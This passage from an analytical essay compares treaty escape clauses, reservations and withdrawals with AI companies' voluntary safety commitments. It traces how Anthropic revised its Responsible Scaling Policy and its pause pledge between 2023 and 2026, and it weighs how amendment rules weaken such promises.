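| 0 | Uses the clause (gains 2) | Uses the clause (gains 40) |
| 10 | Keeps its promise | Uses the clause (gains 30) |
| 100 | Keeps its promise | Abandons the agreement (gains 10) |

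The penalty for using an exception has to lie between 2, the gain from breaking the promise in ordinary times, and 30, the loss if the agreement collapses. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947, part of the penalty was retaliation. A country that raised tariffs against a surge of imports had to consult its trading partners, and they could withdraw concessions of equal value.

Now suppose a company faces the same temptations but loses only 5 by abandoning its promise, while using the exception clause carries a penalty of 10. In a crisis it gains 35 by rewriting its policy and 30 by using the clause, so it rewrites the policy, and the promise no longer holds in ordinary years either. Making the clause stricter would not change this. Applying the model to companies is an inference, and it would fail if staff, customers or investors punished a company heavily for withdrawing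 a promise.

### How many join and how much they promise

Exceptions also affect how many states join a treaty. Suppose ten states negotiate a treaty that requires each member to cut its emissions by 30 tonnes. Without exceptions, four states join and cut a total of 120 tonnes. If exceptions excuse a third of the required cut, five more states join, and the nine members cut 20 tonnes each, for a total of 180. If exceptions excuse two-thirds, the last state joins too, but each member cuts only 10 tonnes and the total falls to 100.

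Michael Gilligan showed in a 2004 model that this trade-off depends on the treaty setting one standard for everyone. If members can promise different amounts, a reluctant state can join without weakening what the others owe. Reservations allow some of this variation, one provision at a time. Safety frameworks allow it fully because each company writes its own. That makes joining easy, but it also lets a company join by promising little more than it would have done anyway.

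Laurence Helfer compared reservations with exit in *Not Fully Committed?* (2006). Both protect a state against the risk that a treaty will turn out badly, but reservations deal with problems the government can foresee when it joins, while exit deals with those that appear later. In an earlier article, *Exiting Treaties* (2005), he counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral agreements since 1945. He argued that a right to leave can encourage states to accept deeper obligations, but makes those obligations less credible if it is too easy to use.

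In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Barbara Koremenos uses a random sample of 234 agreements to study how states combine these tools. She argues that states choose them to fit the problem. An escape clause suits a shock that will pass, while a limited term suits an agreement whose benefits nobody can yet predict. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which she analysed in 2001, had an initial term of 25 years because some governments did not want to renounce nuclear weapons forever before seeing how the treaty worked. The parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. The treaty also lets a state leave on three months' notice, but the state must explain to the UN Security Council which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

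No AI company appears to have promised to keep a safety rule unchanged for a fixed term. A two-year promise might be more credible than a permanent one that the company can change the next day.

### States that left a treaty in order to reserve

A state that wants a new exception after joining a treaty can try to file a late reservation. The UN Secretary-General, who administers many treaties, gives the other parties twelve months to object, and a single objection blocks the reservation. Some governments have avoided this process by withdrawing from the treaty and rejoining with the new reservation.

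Trinidad and Tobago did so in 1998, over the death penalty. In 1993 the Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for several Caribbean states, had ruled in a Jamaican case that executing a prisoner more than five years after sentencing would probably be inhuman. Complaints to international bodies used up part of those five years. The protocol that let prisoners complain to the UN's Human Rights Committee allowed a state to leave on three months' notice. Trinidad and Tobago gave notice on 26 May and rejoined on 26 August, the day its exit took effect, with a reservation excluding complaints from death row.

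Two of its neighbours faced the same problem. Jamaica had given notice of withdrawal in 1997 and never rejoined. Guyana left and re-entered with a similar reservation in January 1999, and has stayed in. Trinidad and Tobago left permanently in 2000, after the Committee had rejected its reservation.

Bolivia used the same method to protect the chewing of coca leaf, a traditional practice that the 1961 drugs convention required it to abolish. It first proposed an amendment, which other states blocked. It then left the convention and rejoined in 2013 with a reservation. Under the convention's rules, objections from a third of the parties would have blocked the reservation, but only fifteen states objected.

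So a treaty can lose a member because it bans new exceptions. But these are a few cases, and each government was determined to keep a particular practice. The cases don't show how often states accept a treaty in full because they can't add exceptions.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI safety levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level, loosely based on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Anthropic promised to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could build models but could not yet meet the safeguards for their level.

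To keep the promise, Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that counts better methods as well as more computing power) and at least every three months. It aimed to set the tests to give warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute below the dangerous level, which left room for the model to grow between tests. If a test gave warning and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training. It would also manage its finances to be able to afford a pause. It expected its most immediate commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints".

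Anthropic's emergency exception was narrow, and its logic differed from that of later competitor clauses. It applied only if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI could help in the defence. Anthropic would then have loosened its restrictions to fight the threat. It expressly refused to relax them, or to lower a model's safety level, merely because other companies' models were also dangerous, since a rival's model posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" do so.

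Thirteen months later, Anthropic reversed that refusal.

| | September 2023 (version 1.0) | October 2024 (version 2.0) | February 2026 (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Pause scaling or delay release whenever safeguards fall behind | Use interim measures that give equal assurance; pause training of equally or more capable models until security is adequate | No general promise to pause; delays in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
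| What could release Anthropic from it | An extreme emergency caused by a clearly bad actor | A rival passing or nearing a threshold without equivalent safeguards, at serious risk to the world | Any change in the scenario's conditions |
| Price | Consult governments and, as far as possible, make the case publicly | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to regulate | None for leaving a scenario |

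Anthropic justified the 2024 exception on the grounds of marginal risk. In the same version of its policy, it also made the pause less likely by putting interim measures first, such as blocking some of a model's answers. The company expected to rarely need stronger steps, such as withdrawing a model or deleting its weights.

Both versions attached the exception to the rule for changing the policy. The 2023 emergency clause appeared under the "Update Process", and the 2024 competitor clause was a footnote to the paragraph on amendments. Anthropic was describing circumstances in which it might rewrite promises that it could already rewrite in any circumstances.

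Anthropic changed its own commitments twice in 2025 without needing an exception. In March it dropped a 2023 promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. In May it narrowed the security standard for its third level to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a few employees could do little to change that. The argument is plausible, but the company made the change in the same month it first applied that level's safeguards.

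Smaller rules changed in a similar way. In October 2024, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and in its new policy it extended the interval from three months to six. The company said that the delay had produced better tests and that a longer interval would prevent rushed ones. That may well be right, but a state that missed a treaty deadline could not, on its own, have doubled the time allowed.

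### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

When Anthropic announced version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, it gave three main reasons. One was that capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that it was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials ended.

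Under the old rules, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling out a crossing was getting harder and depended on subjective assessments. Crossing the threshold would have required a written case about the risks of misaligned models, which is less demanding than a pause.

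Anthropic also cited politics, saying it had hoped governments would act once models reached dangerous levels, but the federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth instead.

Anthropic's remaining reason was that no company could meet the highest safeguards alone. RAND had described its top level of security, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining its future safeguards loosely, but it thought this would go against the policy's intent.

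These reasons all relate to competition. Fortune (2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training while its competitors continued. Anthropic described the change as a pragmatic response to its circumstances and denied that it had given in to market pressure.

The argument about impossible safeguards is the least convincing, because a promise to pause until safeguards are ready is meant for the case in which they are not. Under the 2023 text, Anthropic was not supposed to train a model that nobody could protect against the strongest attackers. The company had discovered that keeping its promise might mean stopping for a very long time.

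### Did Anthropic break its word?

Critics argue that version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy broke earlier promises. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people had relied on those promises when making important decisions. The 2023 text supports the critics. In it, Anthropic called the policy a public commitment and expected most updates to be "incremental", such as a new safety level or a different set of tests, but the company describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite.

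In Anthropic's defence, it had announced from the start that the policy would change, and it published the new version with its reasons. It did not lower the safeguards already in place. In version 3.0, it promised to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, including screening at least as robust as its first screening system. It also added Risk Reports and a requirement for outside review in some cases.

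Anthropic's existing safeguards did not weaken, but that does not address the complaint about the pledge, which mattered mainly for future models. Anthropic no longer promised that its safeguards would keep pace with its models. For models that could help a well-funded team of experts create a novel biological weapon, Anthropic planned in version 3.0 to have protections at least as strong as its existing ones and to apply them to a wider range of uses. It recommended something stricter for the industry as a whole, probably including security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels.

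It is hard to measure how much the public lost, because Anthropic had left the safeguards for its fourth level and above largely undefined. Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it had to choose between pausing and breaking the pledge, so it avoided a plain violation, but that makes little difference to people who had relied on the promise. According to Fortune, the new policy leaves Anthropic "significantly less constrained by its own rules".

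### Four more versions and the rule for amending

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in the next five months.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | The threshold for automated research refers to a doubled pace of AI progress, not doubled productivity of researchers; Anthropic states that it may pause in other situations | Rules out a reading that would have made the threshold easier to reach |
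| 3.2 | 29 April | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews, must approve the reviewers and receives regular briefings | Tighter |
| 3.3 | 26 May | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; revised rules for analysing single models between reports | Unclear |
| 3.4 | 8 July | A constant or slowing pace of progress cannot meet the research threshold; at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, see unredacted reports; reports may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication; Anthropic must disclose redactions | Mixed |

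The commitments didn't weaken steadily across these versions, and the Trust gained real powers. But the threshold for automated research changed twice in about three months. The second change came a week before the date of the models that METR later thought had plausibly crossed the threshold. Anthropic explained that the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had proved hard to define.

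Readers could also struggle to tell how much a revision mattered. On its website, Anthropic said neither of the two main changes in version 3.1 significantly altered the policy's substance. In the policy's list of changes, it said something similar but added that the new definition of the threshold involved "some substantive changes".

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The Trust can reject an outside reviewer, but it cannot veto a change to the promises that the reviewer examines. Anthropic records what has changed and publishes the new version no later than the day it takes effect. In 2024 it had promised to publish changes before they took effect, but the policy now allows same-day publication, which is how Anthropic released version 3.0.

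| | Leaving a treaty | Reserving after joining | Rewriting Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose consent is needed | Nobody's, if the treaty allows exit | Every other party's, at least by silence, unless the treaty allows it | The board's |
| Notice | Set by the treaty, such as three months for the complaints protocol | Twelve months for objections, in UN practice | None |
| What can change | Normally the state must leave the whole treaty | Single provisions | Anything from a phrase to the whole policy |
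| Old duties | Still apply to what happened before the exit | Apply in full until the reservation takes effect | End when the new version takes effect, unless a law or the new text preserves them |

In 1998, Trinidad and Tobago gave up an old commitment and took on a narrower one the same day. Anthropic did the same in one step with Version 3.0. But Trinidad and Tobago had to wait three months, during which prisoners could still complain, and a committee then rejected its new terms. Anthropic did not have to wait, and nobody outside the company could reject the new policy.

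### Too narrow, or too easy to rewrite?

On one reading, Anthropic's pledge failed because its exceptions were too narrow for it to survive competition. A company that must either pause alone or break its word will eventually give up the promise. A workable exception would have let it depart from the promise temporarily and then return to it, as in Rosendorff and Milner's model. The 2023 exception fits this reading because it covered few situations less extreme than a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe.

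The 2024 clause doesn't fit it so well. It covered much the same danger that Anthropic cited in 2026, a rival moving ahead without adequate safeguards. Anthropic could have kept its pledge and waited for that to happen, but it dropped the pledge sixteen months later while conceding that this had not yet happened.

On the other reading, exceptions hardly matter when a company can rewrite the whole commitment. To use the 2024 clause, Anthropic would have had to point to a dangerous rival, acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and campaign for regulation. To rewrite the text, it needed only a board decision and a published document. This reading also explains the 2025 changes, which no exception covered.

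This argument's weakness is that Anthropic kept some expensive promises when it could have rewritten them. It put its third-level safeguards into effect in May 2025, at a cost it found reasonable, and it credits the policy with pushing it to develop them. A promise can evidently influence a company that is free to change it, at least while compliance remains affordable.

Anthropic's conduct in November complicates both readings. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. It had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that he was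 willing to extend it.

So competition had not ruled out every pause. Two months earlier, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could catch up. In the sequel, he wrote that he still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." Anthropic seems unable to accept a pause whose length it doesn't control. A pause under the old pledge would have lasted until the safeguards were ready, however long that took.

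The two readings lead to different predictions about other companies. If narrow exceptions were the problem, OpenAI should keep its promise not to deploy dangerous models without safeguards for longer than Anthropic kept its pledge, because OpenAI has a usable competitor clause. It should also invoke that clause when a rival gives it grounds to. The next companies to abandon their promises should be those with strict promises and no such clause.

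If the power to rewrite promises matters more than the exceptions in them, companies will seldom invoke their exceptions, and revisions will cluster around the time a model approaches a threshold, regardless of what rivals are doing. Promises will also last longest where a law, a contract or a statement to investors makes them harder to withdraw. The next version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework will help test this. If OpenAI removes or weakens its central promise without ever having used the competitor clause, its case will closely resemble Anthropic's.

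The evidence so far suggests that voluntary commitments bind weakly mainly because companies can rewrite them, though most of it comes from one company. If so, deleting exceptions would do little by itself, and companies might respond by promising less. Making commitments harder to amend seems likely to help more. Anthropic could give the Trust a veto over any change that weakens a promise, publish such changes six months before they take effect, or let the old rules govern models already in training. Treaties bind states partly through similar delays and consent requirements. These safeguards would help a company keep its word only if it could not remove them by a simple amendment, so the veto would also have to cover changes to the amendment rule.
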